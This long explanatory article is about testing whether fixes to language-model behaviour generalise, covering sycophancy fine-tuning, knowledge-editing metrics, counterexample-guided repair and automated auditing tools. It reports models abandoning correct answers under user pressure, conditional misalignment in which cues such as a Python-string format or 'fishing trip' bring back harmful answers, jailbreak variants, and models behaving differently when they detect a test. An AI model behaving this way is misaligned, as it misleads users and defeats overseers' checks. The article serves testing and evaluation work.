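# Testing whether a fix to a machine learning system's behaviour generalises

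## What a behavioural fix is and how it can fail to generalise

A behavioural fix is a change to a machine learning system meant to stop a specific unwanted behaviour, such as a chatbot inventing references or a coding model calling a function that its library has removed. Developers usually learn of the fault from a few reported examples. They change the system, rerun the examples and see them pass. The fix generalises if it also works in the other situations the developers had in mind and doesn't change behaviour that was already correct, but rerunning the reported examples tests neither condition.

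Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gaps*, define the repair of a language model as a modification that "corrects a specified failure while preserving unrelated behavior". A repair has to do both. Making a chatbot refuse every question would stop it from inventing references, but this would not count as a repair because the chatbot would also stop answering questions it used to answer correctly.

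### Kinds of fix

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples of the wanted behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own replies, and training makes it more likely to produce those that human raters or an automatic check score highly. Editing changes the specific parameters (the numbers that training sets) that store a fact, such as the names of a function's arguments. Unlearning is further training that aims to remove a body of knowledge or a skill. Steering leaves the parameters unchanged and adds a vector to the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing a reply. Developers can also change the model's instructions, usually by rewriting the system prompt, the text it receives before every conversation. An output filter is a separate program that checks each reply and blocks those it classes as unacceptable.

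Retraining is expensive and may disturb unrelated behaviour, as Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) point out in *PatchBench*. Steering is attractive because in principle it suppresses one behaviour and leaves the rest of the model as it was. A new system prompt costs almost nothing, but sometimes it has little effect. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) instructed Qwen3-4B, a small open model, not to change its answer without a reason. The share of correct answers that it dropped when challenged went from 7.9% to 7.3%, so the instruction had no measurable effect. None of these methods guarantees that a fix will work on untried inputs, so the same tests apply to all of them.

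### An invented example: the tutoring assistant

In a hypothetical example, a student asks a tutoring assistant built on a language model for 12 × 15. The assistant answers 180, and the student writes back, "I got 170." The assistant apologises and agrees that the answer is 170. Several teachers report similar dialogues. The developers write a few thousand dialogues in which a student objects to a correct answer and the tutor politely stands by it, then fine-tune the assistant on them. In the reported dialogue, the assistant now stands by 180.

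The scope of a fix is the written description of the situations in which it should change behaviour. Here the scope is roughly "a student objects to an answer that is correct". When the assistant has made a mistake and the student rightly objects, the exchange looks almost the same but falls outside the scope. The assistant conceded in such cases before the fix and must still do so afterwards. A protected exception is an input of this kind, which resembles the failure but for which the old behaviour was correct.

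The fault is common in real models, and researchers call it sycophancy, a model's excessive deference to what its user seems to believe. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) asked four open models questions, then replied to each correct answer with a wrong one and "Are you sure?". Llama-3.1-8B gave up 70.5% of its correct answers and Qwen3-8B gave up 17.1%, averaged over four sets of questions. The invented fix also has real counterparts. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), researchers paired each plain question with a copy in which the user states a preference for an incorrect answer, and used the model's own reply to the plain question as the training target.

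### Three ways of failing

Suppose nearly all the training dialogues concerned arithmetic. The fine-tuned assistant then keeps its answer of 180, but when a history student insists that King John sealed Magna Carta in 1225, it drops the correct date of 1215 and apologises. This is under-generalisation, where a fix works on the reported cases but not on others within its scope. Canesse and colleagues also use the term this way for repairs against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. A repair may block the exact prompt that exposed the fault but fail on a close variant.

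A fix can even worsen the behaviour it was meant to correct. Ma and colleagues trained four models to keep correct answers under pressure, then tested them on questions held back from training. Three of the models yielded less on every set of questions. Qwen3-8B, which had yielded least before training, yielded more on every set, by between 4.5 and 17.4 percentage points. A developer who applied the training to Qwen3-8B because it had worked on the other three would have made the model worse.

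Now suppose the assistant holds firm in every subject, even when the student has caught a real mistake. This is over-generalisation, the spread of a fix to protected exceptions, and there is plenty of evidence that fixes to sycophancy cause it. Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on dialogues in which the right move was to hold firm, using a set of fact-checking questions. Yielding to bare pressure dropped by 32.9 points, so a test of yielding alone would have counted the fix as a success. But the model also became less likely to correct its wrong answers after seeing good evidence. Its correction rate dropped by 53.7 points when the evidence came as a reference note and by 48.9 points when the user offered it as a personal claim.

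*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports a similar pattern. In 1,000 cases where models had answered wrongly, a simulated user gave the correct answer but said they were not sure. Models fine-tuned against sycophancy accepted 27.4% to 46.7% of these corrections. Models trained with the reinforcement learning method the paper proposes accepted 64.8% to 79.6%.

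Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that deferring to a mistaken user is one instance of models' general and mostly useful tendency to revise an answer when new information arrives. A fix that weakens this tendency lowers the sycophancy score but also makes the model less likely to learn from good sources. Their comparison of two frontier models shows that the score can mislead when used alone. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78%, which makes Opus 5 look far more robust. But when a credible source made the same suggestion, Opus 5 adopted it in only 27% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 98%. This comparison did not involve a fix, but when Shapira and colleagues added system prompts that warned only against deferring to the user, adoption of the credible source's answers fell as well.

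The damage can sometimes be avoided. Ma and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same fact-checking questions with a mixture of dialogues, some in which it should hold firm and some in which it should give way to evidence. Yielding fell by 26.4 points, which was most of the earlier improvement, and correction on evidence rose slightly instead of falling sharply. Depending on the model, the mixture failed to improve both behaviours together on one to three of the four sets of questions. Still, the lesson for the tutoring assistant's developers is to include training dialogues in which the student is right.

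The set-up of the test also affects how much over-generalisation a tester sees. Lee found a steering vector that stopped Qwen3-4B from abandoning correct answers (the rate fell from 6.1% to zero) but also cut the share of wrong answers it corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%. He ran that test without letting the model reason before its final answer. When he capped the unsteered model's reply to a challenge at 96 tokens (the word fragments in which language models write), it corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2%. A tester who allows only short replies may therefore record little self-correction before the fix, which limits how large a loss the test can show.

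The last way of failing, conditional failure, is the hardest to notice. The fault disappears from ordinary tests but returns when a particular cue is present. Suppose the assistant now holds firm in all subjects, concedes when it should, and passes every ordinary test. When a school pastes in its old worksheet template, the assistant gives way to wrong objections under that template's header, just as it did before. The arithmetic-only fix also works in some places and not in others, but a sensible tester would vary the subject matter anyway, and nobody has a reason to think that a worksheet header matters.

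Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) produced failures of this kind on purpose in *Conditional misalignment*. A model fine-tuned to write insecure code without warning the user is known to also start giving harmful answers on subjects unrelated to code. One proposed remedy is to mix harmless conversations into the training data, and it seemed to work on the standard questions. GPT-4o gave harmful answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up as much as 90% of the mixture. The researchers then added a system prompt that asked for each answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the code in the training data. The rate rose to 22.3% for a model trained on 20% insecure code, and to 25.0% for one trained on 90%.

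The cue can be a topic as well as a format. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, one in five of which was a fish dish with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers to the remark "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but it gave them 8.7% of the time when "fishing trip" replaced "road trip". Such faults can also survive further training. Models fine-tuned on insecure code, and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, could give no harmful answers to the standard questions and still misbehave when a prompt contained cues from code, so a developer who saw only the standard results would have believed the fault was gone. The remedies did often lower the rate of harmful answers, even with the cue present.

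### Why passing the original case is weak evidence

After fine-tuning, the tutoring assistant stands by 180. One explanation is that it now handles objections better in general. Another is that it has memorised what to say when a student disputes 12 × 15. Bayes' rule shows how far the pass should move anyone between the two:

odds of "general" against "memorised" after the pass = odds before × P(pass | general) / P(pass | memorised)

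Both probabilities on the right are close to 1, so their ratio is too, and the odds barely change. The pass does count against a third explanation, that the fix did nothing, but only if the case failed beforehand. Canesse and colleagues require this in their benchmark, where a harmful prompt that the model already refuses does not count as a target for repair. To distinguish the general fix from the memorised one, a tester needs a case that the memorised fix would probably fail, such as a held-out test hidden from whoever or whatever builds and selects the fix.

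Memorising is an ordinary outcome of training, and a model can memorise something as minor as the wording of a request. Gu and colleagues build patches by changing a small set of neurons in a coding model. They note that a patch fitted to one phrasing of a request is tied to the activations that phrasing produces, so they fit each patch to four versions of the same request, including a narrative and a single sentence.

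Software engineers dealt with these problems first, and have long rerun old tests after every change to a program to catch repairs that break something else, a practice known as regression testing. The closer precedent is automatic program repair, in which a tool edits a faulty program until it passes a set of tests. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) tested two such tools on 998 faulty programs by students in an introductory course, using one set of tests to build the patches and a separate set to judge them. For both tools, the median patch passed all of the first set but only 75% of the second. The students' own corrections had the same problem, with no significant difference from the tools. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined one of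 those tools, GenProg, which earlier work had credited with repairing 55 of 105 defects in larger programs, and judged its patches correct for only 2 defects. Of the 110 patches that passed their tests, 104 amounted to deleting part of what the program did.

One of the student programs, meant to return the median of three numbers, shows how this happens. It worked for most inputs but returned nothing for 2, 0, 1, where the answer is 1. GenProg's patch in effect made the program return the third number whenever the second is smaller than the first, unless an earlier check had already determined the answer. The patched program gives the right answer for 2, 0, 1, and it passes all six building tests because that is the only one in which the second number is smaller than the first. On the instructor's seven tests, which the tool had not used for this patch, it returned 8 as the median of 6, 2,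 8 and 2 as the median of 8, 6, 2. The student's faulty version had got both right, and the program's score on those tests fell from six to five after the patch.

### What each kind of test can find out

Five kinds of test help show whether a fix generalises, and each measures something different. Testers search for counterexamples, which are inputs within the scope on which the fixed system still misbehaves. For the tutoring assistant, that means testing disputes over dates, grammar and chemistry as well as sums. Tests on protected exceptions show whether the fix has damaged behaviour that was right. These two kinds of test need separate scores, because a search for counterexamples would find no fault in an assistant that never concedes, since holding firm is correct in every case within the scope.

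Testers use mutations to find out what the behaviour depends on. A mutation is a controlled change to an input, made knowing how the correct response should be affected. Software engineers developed this idea as metamorphic testing. The assistant should still stand by its correct answer if the tester only rewords the student's objection. If the tester replaces that answer with a wrong one and leaves the objection unchanged, the assistant should concede. Adding a worksheet header should not affect the response, so this kind of mutation can expose a conditional failure, but only if the tester thinks to try the header.

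Adversarial probing is a search for failures that adapts to the fix under test, and it shows whether a determined person can bring the fault back. A prober who finds that blunt objections no longer work might try flattery, then an invented textbook quotation, and keep whatever works best. Transfer tests measure how far the improvement extends to tasks, settings or models that were not used to build the fix. The developers might test the assistant on essay feedback, or apply the same fine-tuning to the next version of the underlying model. They would also have to decide whether essay feedback is within the fix's scope, because otherwise nobody can say whether a failure there counts against the fix.

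## Stating what the fix must change and what it must leave alone

Before testing a fix, the tutoring assistant's developers need to know how the unfixed assistant behaves and to write down how the fixed one should behave. They reproduce the failure, measure how often it occurs, write the scope and list the protected exceptions. They also set an acceptance rule, which states what results count as a pass. They then freeze all of this before testing, because developers who start from the test results can usually find some description of the fix under which it worked.

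### Reproducing the failure

The developers first run the reported dialogue on the unfixed assistant, using the student's model version, system prompt and sampling settings. Language models normally pick each token partly at random, so a single run reveals little about how often the assistant fails. Suppose the assistant gives up 180 in 30 of 50 runs, while a chemistry dialogue from another teacher's report fails in only 2 of 50. The developers apply a fix, run each dialogue ten more times and see no failures. If the fix did nothing and the true failure rates are 60% and 4%, the chance of ten clean runs is 0.4¹⁰, about 1 in 10,000, for the arithmetic dialogue and 0.96¹⁰, about 66%, for the chemistry one. The clean runs are therefore strong evidence that the assistant's behaviour changed in the arithmetic dialogue, but almost no evidence that it changed in the chemistry one.

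A prompt that the system already handles can't test a fix, because it would pass without one. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression*, define an edit so that the model's answer must differ from the wanted answer beforehand. PatchBench has the same requirement. Including prompts that already pass makes a fix look better than it is. If the unfixed assistant passes 40 of 100 test dialogues and the fixed one passes the same 40 and 30 more, its score is 70%, but the fix has corrected half of the 60 failures.

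### Writing the scope and the acceptance rule

Suppose the developers write the scope as "less sycophantic". One tester might collect disputes over sums, another weak essays to see whether the assistant flatters their authors, and a third might count how often it agrees with students. They could reach opposite verdicts on the same fix. A more precise scope would be "When the assistant has correctly answered a question that has one accepted answer, and the student disputes the answer without giving evidence against it, the assistant should keep its answer and explain it, in every school subject and however often the student objects."

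| Test dialogue | With the scope "less sycophantic" | With the precise scope |
|---|---|---|
| Student replies "I got 170" to a correct 180 | Included | In scope: keep 180 |
| Student insists on 1225 for Magna Carta | Included if the tester thinks of history | In scope: keep 1215 |
| Student wants praise for a weak essay | Included by some testers | Outside this fix |
| Student catches a real mistake | Unclear, and a tester who counts agreement would score conceding as a failure | Protected exception: concede |
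| Student offers 0.5 where the assistant gave ½ | Unclear | Protected exception: accept both |

Precise wording also exposes decisions that the developers would otherwise make by accident, such as whether "my textbook says 170" counts as evidence. The assistant can check a multiplication, so a textbook shouldn't change its answer, but a textbook could reasonably make it less sure of a disputed historical date. The developers might settle on the wording "evidence that would give a competent teacher reason to reconsider".

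The acceptance rule needs a separate limit for each kind of error. If 90 of 100 test dialogues are within the scope and 10 are protected exceptions, an assistant that never concedes scores 90% while failing all 10 exceptions. A better rule would allow the assistant to give up a correct answer in at most 2% of runs overall and 5% in any one subject. It would also set a numerical limit on how much less often the assistant may accept valid corrections than it did before the fix. The developers should say who or what judges the replies, and how to score a reply such as "You may be right, let's check."

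Freezing means saving a dated copy of the scope, exceptions, acceptance rule and test settings before anyone tests the fix, and hiding the test cases from whoever builds it. If the fix fails on history questions, nobody can then claim that the scope only covered arithmetic. If the developers later discover that they wrote the scope badly, they should keep the old result, write a new scope and test the fix against it with fresh cases.

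### The criteria for editing facts

Researchers who edit facts in language models have the most developed formal version of these ideas. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, start with a question x_e that the model f answers wrongly and a wanted answer y_e. They divide all other inputs into a set I, where the edit should take effect, and a set O, where it should not. The edited model f′ should then satisfy:

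f′(x) = y_e if x is in I, and f′(x) = f(x) if x is in O

They measure success with three averages, in which 1[...] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise:

reliability = average of 1[f′(x_e) = y_e] over the edited questions

generalisation = average of 1[f′(x) = y_e] over rewordings x of those questions

locality = average of 1[f′(x) = f(x)] over questions x in O

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) has a test set with an entry in which a model has wrongly answered "To whom was Grete Stern married?" and the edit should make it answer "Horacio Coppola". The tester repeats the question to check reliability, asks "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?" to check generalisation, and asks when the clock tower in London was built to check locality. If the edited model answers the original question correctly, gets three of four rewordings right and leaves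 19 of 20 unrelated answers unchanged, it scores 1 for reliability, 0.75 for generalisation and 0.95 for locality.

Locality is a weaker requirement than it may seem. The formula compares the edited model with the original, so if the original had the wrong date for the clock tower, the edited model must keep that wrong date. The tower is also unrelated to Stern, whereas a question about where she was born would be closer to a protected exception.

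Portability, the fourth criterion, measures whether the model can use the new fact in reasoning. In an example from *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023), a model edited to name a new president of the United States should also be able to name that president's party. Yao and colleagues test portability by replacing the subject with an alias, reversing the relation ("Who was Horacio Coppola's wife?"), or asking a question that needs one more step ("In which city was Grete Stern's husband born?"). They tried ROME, an editor that rewrites the layer where a model appears to store a fact, on the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J. On ZsRE, a standard set of factual questions, it scored 99.2% for reliability, 94.9% for generalisation and 99.2% for locality. Its portability scores were 37.4% with aliases, 46.4% on reversed questions and 50.9% on questions with an extra step.

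### Testing what follows from a change

The formula for f′ assigns the same answer, y_e, to every input in I. That works for rewordings but not for consequences, since the right answer to the question about the husband's birthplace is a city rather than y_e. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark of such consequences. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) lists the benchmark's six types of test. Logical generalisation covers facts that the edit implies, such as whom Coppola married. Two types, both called compositionality, combine the edit with another fact, and subject aliasing uses another name for the subject. The remaining two check that the edit hasn't changed facts it should leave alone. Relation specificity covers the subject's other attributes, such as Stern's birthplace, and preservation covers lists, where adding a sibling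 should not delete the existing siblings.

The editing methods in the original experiments often failed to update facts that followed from an edit, and models did worst on the two compositional types. Stating the new fact in the prompt gave the best results. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five editing methods on RippleEdits with GPT-J in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so correctly, but 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong.

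That second figure looks very different from ROME's 99.2% for locality on the same model. The two experiments used different questions, and much of the gap is probably due to how close those questions were to the edited fact. Huang and colleagues found more damage where the model's internal representations of the preserved facts lay closer to that of the edited fact. They didn't manipulate this distance, so the finding is a correlation, but it gives testers a reason to check neighbouring facts as well as more distant ones, such as those about London clock towers.

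The fix to the tutoring assistant should also carry over to answers that depend on the disputed one. If the assistant stands by 180 and the student then asks for 20 more than the answer, it should reply 200. An assistant that politely defends 180 and then replies 190 has learned what to say in a dispute but still calculates from the student's answer. The developers can add such follow-up questions to the scope.

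### How the test set-up inflated success

Yang and colleagues asked why editors with near-perfect published scores did poorly at correcting a model's real mistakes. They traced the difference to four features of earlier evaluations. Testers in those evaluations asked the exact question used for the edit, with no surrounding instructions. They used teacher forcing, a training technique in which the model predicts each token from the correct preceding tokens rather than its own. They also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer and gave partial credit for each matching token.

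Suppose an edited model would begin its answer about Stern's husband with "Juan". Under teacher forcing, the tester marks that word wrong but supplies "Horacio" before the model predicts the next one. Given "Horacio", the model may well produce "Coppola", and it then scores 50% if each name is a single token. A real user would have seen "Juan" followed by whatever surname the model produced.

To make the test realistic, Yang and colleagues put a short instruction before each question and let the model continue from its own output until it stopped naturally. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then judged the answer. They also built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three existing collections, and tested each model only on the questions it had answered wrongly before editing. They tested six editing methods on three models of seven or eight billion parameters, applying each edit separately to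 a fresh copy of the original model.

Average reliability on QAEdit was 95.6% with the earlier set-up and 38.9% with the realistic one. (The paper's headline figure of 38.5% is for one model, Llama-2-7b-chat.) Harder questions can't explain the drop, because reliability also fell on the older benchmarks, from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact. Generalisation on QAEdit fell from 77.9% to 35.1%. Editors that had looked equally good also got very different results in the realistic test. ROME still corrected 55.5% to 69.1% of the mistakes, depending on the model, but GRACE, which keeps its edits in a separate store, fell from at least 98% to below 2%.

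Yang and colleagues then varied one feature at a time on 3,000 questions with Llama-3-8b. The stopping point often affected scores most. With no instruction before the question, a fine-tuning method called FT-M scored 100% when they cut the answer at the correct length and 20.2% when they let the model finish. Edited models often gave the right answer and kept going. One correctly answered "April 1st" to a question about April Fools' Day, then added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". Another repeated the name of Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen over and over. Teacher forcing also made a large difference for some editors. With the instruction in place, removing teacher forcing lowered the score of an editor called WISE from 83.8% to 59.2%. Replacing partial credit with the judge lowered scores by at most 11 points.

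Some of the drop occurs because the judge is instructed to mark an answer incorrect if the model repeats it several times, though some users would forgive the repetition. Choices like whether to accept repeated answers belong in the acceptance rule before testing starts.

When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in succession to the same model, average reliability on QAEdit fell further, to between 6.5% and 12.4% depending on the model. The individual scores also show why an acceptance rule shouldn't average reliability with locality. On Llama-2-7b-chat, GRACE corrected 1.5% of the mistakes and had perfect locality, while FT-M corrected 53.1% and had a locality of 7.2%. Averaging the two scores would give GRACE 51% and FT-M 30%, ranking GRACE well ahead even though it corrected almost nothing. A rule that set a separate minimum for each score would reject both editors.

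### Whether newer editors do better

Newer editors keep more of their success when the model has to answer without teacher forcing. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 1,000 facts. Without teacher forcing, reliability fell from 96.2% to 78.0% for AlphaEdit, from 93.6% to 72.5% for RLEdit and from 89.9% to 58.5% for UltraEdit. The unedited model scored 45.7% with teacher forcing and 18.1% without it, so about half of each editor's score with teacher forcing was there before any edit.

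They then offered the edited models a choice that included the old answer and the new one. AlphaEdit's model chose the new answer 79.4% of the time, compared with 41.9% for RLEdit, 37.3% for UltraEdit and 33.7% for the unedited model. (The paper's discussion puts RLEdit and UltraEdit below the unedited model, which doesn't match these figures, but their gain is small at best.) Generating an answer can also be the stricter test. In *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026), a fine-tuned model scored 0.957 when it only had to rank the taught answer above others, and 0.196 when it had to generate the answer. Neither format is always stricter, so developers should test the form of answer that their users will see.

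*Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) introduces an editor, GLIME, and reports better results for it. After a long series of edits to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GLIME scored 83.0% for reliability and 80.0% for generalisation without teacher forcing, against 60.4% and 51.4% for AlphaEdit. Both editors still did poorly on questions that require several steps of reasoning from an edited fact, where GLIME scored 18.4% and AlphaEdit 7.9%. Edits also last longer than they used to. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an addition to existing editors that allowed more than 20,000 successive edits without a clear collapse, but it uses the field's standard measures, so its scores are hard to compare with the realistic ones.

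### Who writes the scope, and what to do about disagreement

Teachers can reasonably disagree about how a tutor should treat a mistaken student, unlike a factual question such as whom Grete Stern married, which records can settle. The developers who build the fix shouldn't write the scope alone, because they may limit it to "disputes over sums" if their training dialogues are about sums. The teachers who reported the fault know which situations matter in class, but they may forget the times when the assistant was right to concede. A sensible arrangement is for the teachers to draft the scope and subject specialists to add exceptions, with one named person responsible for approving the result before work on the fix begins.

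A trial run can show whether the scope is worded clearly enough. Suppose two teachers separately label the same 40 dialogues and agree on 34. Four of the six disagreements are about wording, because one teacher counted "my textbook says 170" as evidence and the other didn't, and the developers can resolve those by rewriting the scope. In the other two dialogues, the student has objected three times and is getting upset. One teacher wants the assistant to repeat that the answer is 180, and the other wants it to leave the answer aside and ask to see the student's working.

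Clearer wording won't help there, because the teachers want different things. They may still agree on a minimum, for example that the assistant must never say 170 is correct, in which case the developers can accept either response. Otherwise the person responsible for the scope has to choose, or each school could have its own setting. The tester can also score the fix twice, once with each teacher's labels. If it passes both times, the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If it passes only once, the developers should report both results, since an average would hide that the verdict depends on which teacher they follow.

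## Searching for counterexamples

Once the developers have frozen the scope and built a fix, they can look for counterexamples, specific cases that show what the fix has missed. They look wherever failure seems likely rather than trying to estimate how often the assistant fails in ordinary use, so the share of failures they find will usually be higher than the share students would see.

### Where counterexamples come from

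Logs of real use are a good place to start, because nobody can dismiss a student's real dialogue as contrived. The developers can replay old disputes through the fixed assistant, but they should stop at the first reply that differs from the log, since the student's later messages were responding to the original reply. Logs cover only what has already happened, and incident reports cover even less, because a student who talks the assistant into a wrong date usually believes it and doesn't report it.

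People who know the subject can write cases that no student has sent yet. A chemistry teacher, for example, knows which wrong answers pupils defend most confidently. But the work is slow, and the results depend heavily on who does it. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) complained in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* that testers of language systems relied on "highly variable human creativity and extensive labor".

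Contrast sets make writing test inputs more systematic. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) defines a contrast set as any sample of inputs x′, with their correct labels, that satisfy d(x, x′) < ε for an existing test input x, where d measures the distance between two inputs and ε limits that distance. A model is consistent on the set only if it gets every member right.

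Suppose x is the dialogue in which the assistant answers 180 and the student writes "I got 170." A teacher adds four neighbours. In three, the student disputes a correct answer in slightly different words or with different numbers. In the fourth, the assistant has said 170 and the student correctly objects that the answer should be 180. An assistant that never concedes gets four of the five dialogues right, or 80%, but it isn't consistent on the set. Experts choose neighbours close to the point where the correct answer changes, so consistency should be better evidence of whether a model has learned the task than accuracy on randomly chosen examples.

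In Ribeiro and Lundberg's AdaTest, a language model proposes tests and a person checks them, sorts them and steers the model towards better ones. When the person has found enough bugs, the developers fix them and testing resumes. Across eight tasks, Ribeiro and Lundberg found that users were five to ten times more effective at finding bugs with AdaTest than with existing approaches.

Automated auditing agents now do much of this work without a person writing each message. Anthropic released one called Petri in October 2025. The tester writes a seed instruction describing a scenario, such as a student who keeps disputing a correct answer and gets increasingly frustrated. An auditor model plays the student, and a judge model scores the transcript for the unwanted behaviour. The auditor can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different message.

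Petri 3.0 came out in May 2026, when Anthropic handed development to the non-profit Meridian Labs, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*. Its add-on, Dish, addresses the problem that models can often tell from artificial details that they are in a simulated test, and may then behave differently. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, the add-on audits coding agents such as Claude Code inside the software that normally runs them, with their real system prompts and tools. The tutoring assistant isn't a coding agent, but its developers can likewise audit it with the system prompt and software that students use.

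*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) introduced a companion tool to Petri that also generates the scenarios, and the tool now runs inside Petri. A model analyses a description of the behaviour, then writes seed instructions and a scoring guide from 1 to 10 for Petri's auditor and judge to use (Meridian Labs, *Petri Bloom*). The developers could use the wording of their scope as the description. Testers can use Petri alone to try a particular scenario or to explore, and Bloom when they need many scenarios for a single behaviour.

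A person should still read some of the transcripts. Gupta and colleagues measured a rank correlation of 0.86 between human scores and those of Claude Opus 4.1 as judge on 40 transcripts, but they had refined the judge's instructions partly in response to that model's earlier mistakes. The judge may also decline to score a transcript. Petri has kept such transcripts and marked them as refusals since version 3.0.6, according to release notes from Meridian Labs. A tester who skips them may miss real failures.

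### The counterexample-guided loop

In the counterexample-guided loop, developers propose a fix, and a tester or program searches for an input on which the fix fails. When the search finds such an input, called a witness, the developers revise the fix and the search runs again. Computer scientists developed this loop for program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs that meet a specification.

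Regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to describe what text to accept, are a good small example because a computer can check every proposed counterexample. Suppose the task is to accept only text made up entirely of seven or more letters.

| Round | Proposed pattern | What it accepts | Witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `[a-z]{7}` | Exactly seven lower-case letters | "Sundays", wrongly rejected |
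| 2 | `.*[a-zA-Z]{7,}.*` | Any text with seven or more letters in a row | "7 Sundays", wrongly accepted |
| 3 | `[a-zA-Z]{7,}` | Seven or more letters and nothing else | None found |

"Sundays" is a false negative, a string that the pattern should accept but rejects, so the pattern is too narrow. "7 Sundays" is a false positive, a string that the pattern should reject but accepts, so the pattern is too broad. *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction* (Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy, 2026) reports the repair that changes the second pattern to the third. The rest of the example is invented.

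Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy gave Gemini 3 Flash Preview 30 tasks of this kind, each described in words. A reference pattern supplied the correct results for 24 test strings, 12 to accept and 12 to reject. After each failed attempt, the model received up to two strings that its pattern had wrongly rejected and up to two that it had wrongly accepted. With these examples, it solved 27 of the 30 within four attempts. It solved 8 when the feedback was only a general request to correct the pattern, 7 when it was only the number of failed checks, and 5 when it had a single attempt. In a longer run with the same kind of feedback as in the first condition, it solved all 30 within seven attempts.

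Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy call the 24 strings a hidden set, but the witnesses came from the same strings, so a pattern could pass partly by fitting strings already shown to the model. This may explain some of the advantage over the other kinds of feedback. They therefore added a further search called hardening, in which they compared each successful pattern with the reference on up to 320 new strings close to the task, returned up to four mismatches and allowed one repair. They did this at most twice per task. Only 23 of the 30 patterns ended with no known mismatch. The other seven had faults such as accepting an empty string or allowing extra text around the wanted part.

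For the tutoring assistant, giving up 1215 as the date of Magna Carta counts as a false negative, because the fix had no effect where it should have. Refusing to concede a real mistake counts as a false positive. Developers who revise the fix using only cases where the assistant wrongly gave way may make it more likely to reject valid corrections each time, so they also need to run the protected exceptions in every round.

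In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) automated a similar process for language models. Starting from one example of unsafe behaviour, their agent generates hypotheses about what triggers it. For each hypothesis, the agent writes queries meant to trigger the behaviour and harmless ones that the model should answer normally, then fine-tunes the model. They report that A3 reduced failures such as sycophancy and political bias more than baselines that don't adapt did.

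### What to do with a find

Before anyone acts on a counterexample, the tester should confirm that the output is wrong. One of the descriptions in the regular-expression experiment asked for text that "contains 'dog', a character, or a numeral". The model's pattern accepted any text with "dog" in it, but after hardening it accepted only the bare word "dog" or a single letter, digit or underscore, so it rejected "hot dog", which fits the description. Presumably the reference pattern rejected such strings too, in which case the loop brought the pattern closer to the reference and further from the description. A person who compared the witnesses with the description would have noticed the mismatch.

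The tester should then rerun the input about ten times, because a single rerun would usually miss a failure that occurs in only 20% of runs. Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times and found that those with middling average scores varied most from run to run. The tester should estimate the failure rate from the reruns alone. The original run drew attention because it failed, so including it would inflate the estimate.

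Shrinking the input makes the cause of a failure easier to see. The tester removes one part at a time and keeps each cut that doesn't stop the failure. Suppose the assistant abandons its answer of 1215 in a nine-message dialogue that includes a compliment, a complaint about homework and the claim that everyone else in the class wrote 1225. If the tester removes the compliment and the complaint, the assistant still abandons its answer about as often, but it keeps the answer once the tester removes the claim about the class. The tester has to run the dialogue several times after each cut and check that the shorter version is still within the scope.

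A single counterexample can have two causes. The pattern `[a-z]{7}` rejects "Thursday" because it has a capital letter and because it is eight letters long. "Sundays" fails only because of the capital and "thursday" only because of the length, so the tester should record both words.

Counterexamples with a common cause should be grouped, because developers need to fix the cause rather than each example. In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) built a tool for finding such groups. The user describes a kind of image in words, the tool retrieves matching images from a large public collection, and the user labels some of them to see whether the model fails consistently. For language models, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, search directly for categories of ordinary user queries that cause failures.

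The tester can check a suspected cause with fresh cases, for example ten disputes in which the student appeals to classmates and ten matched disputes without that appeal. If the assistant gives way in seven of the disputes with the appeal and only one without it, the suspicion is probably right.

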